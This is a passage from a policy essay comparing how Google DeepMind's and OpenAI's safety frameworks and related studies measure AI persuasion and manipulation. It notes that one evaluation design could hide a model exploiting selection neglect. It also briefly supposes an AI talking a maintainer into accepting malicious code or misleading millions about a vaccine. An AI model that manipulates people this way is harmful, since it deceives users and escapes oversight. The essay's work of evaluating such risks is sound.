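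That last concern fits the evidence well, since many participants in the trials thought that one-sided chatbots were fairly neutral. But each company decides what to measure, sets its own risk levels, and must act when it finds the risk unacceptable by its own criteria. It could meet those criteria with a trial of how far its model changes opinions, which wouldn't distinguish errors from learning, or it could choose a test that distinguishes them.

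### Google DeepMind's capability level

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way likely to cause severe harm. Reaching a critical level triggers a review of whether the company's safeguards are adequate.

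Akbulut and colleagues' experiments expand the tests Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3 Pro. They measure how much more often people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to the model than after reading cards, and how often the model uses manipulative tactics.

Comparing the model with the cards could hide the errors that matter. The cards were also one-sided, so people who ignored missing evidence (selection neglect) could be misled in both groups, and subtracting one group's results from the other's would remove that part of the effect. A model that exploited selection neglect as much as the cards did would therefore appear to have no influence. The comparison would also make a model look dangerous if it only explained good evidence better than the cards did. Adding a group that saw the cards for both sides would help separate the effect of selection neglect from that of better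 explanation.

Experiments with people are still the right place to start. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues that automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's answers but can't show how well those arguments work, because that depends on the user. Testing the cap takes many questions, and trials can be large enough to include them. AISI reports that its experiments covered 19 models, more than 700 political issues and over 76,000 participants. But those issues were matters of opinion, and testing the cap requires questions with known answers.

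### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of its main categories of risk. The highest persuasion threshold in the first version of its Preparedness Framework described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. This is close to full manipulation, so a model could have exploited many smaller human errors without reaching it.

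The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) dropped its persuasion category. The framework now covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not assess it against each one.

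The trials give this decision some support. Most of the changes in opinion that Hackenburg and colleagues measured faded within months, and corrections reversed false beliefs. But a correction can't undo a vote or recover money sent to a fraudster. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi conceded that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society but denied that this excuses OpenAI. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue.

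OpenAI still prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views, and it investigates influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from. Tracing content could expose coordinated accounts, though a label that only identifies content as AI-generated would probably do little. None of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability that would delay a model's release.

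The framework still covers one kind of persuasion indirectly. OpenAI studies "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions such as a cyberattack, and its definition includes successful social engineering when the plan requires it. This could cover an AI that talks a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but not one that misleads millions of people about a vaccine.

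In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise the framework. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and security, and it didn't mention persuasion. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it rated its new model's cybersecurity capabilities as critical under the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards such as sandboxing, blocking and monitoring.

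OpenAI has also signed the EU code, so it has agreed to assess harmful manipulation there even though its own framework doesn't track it.
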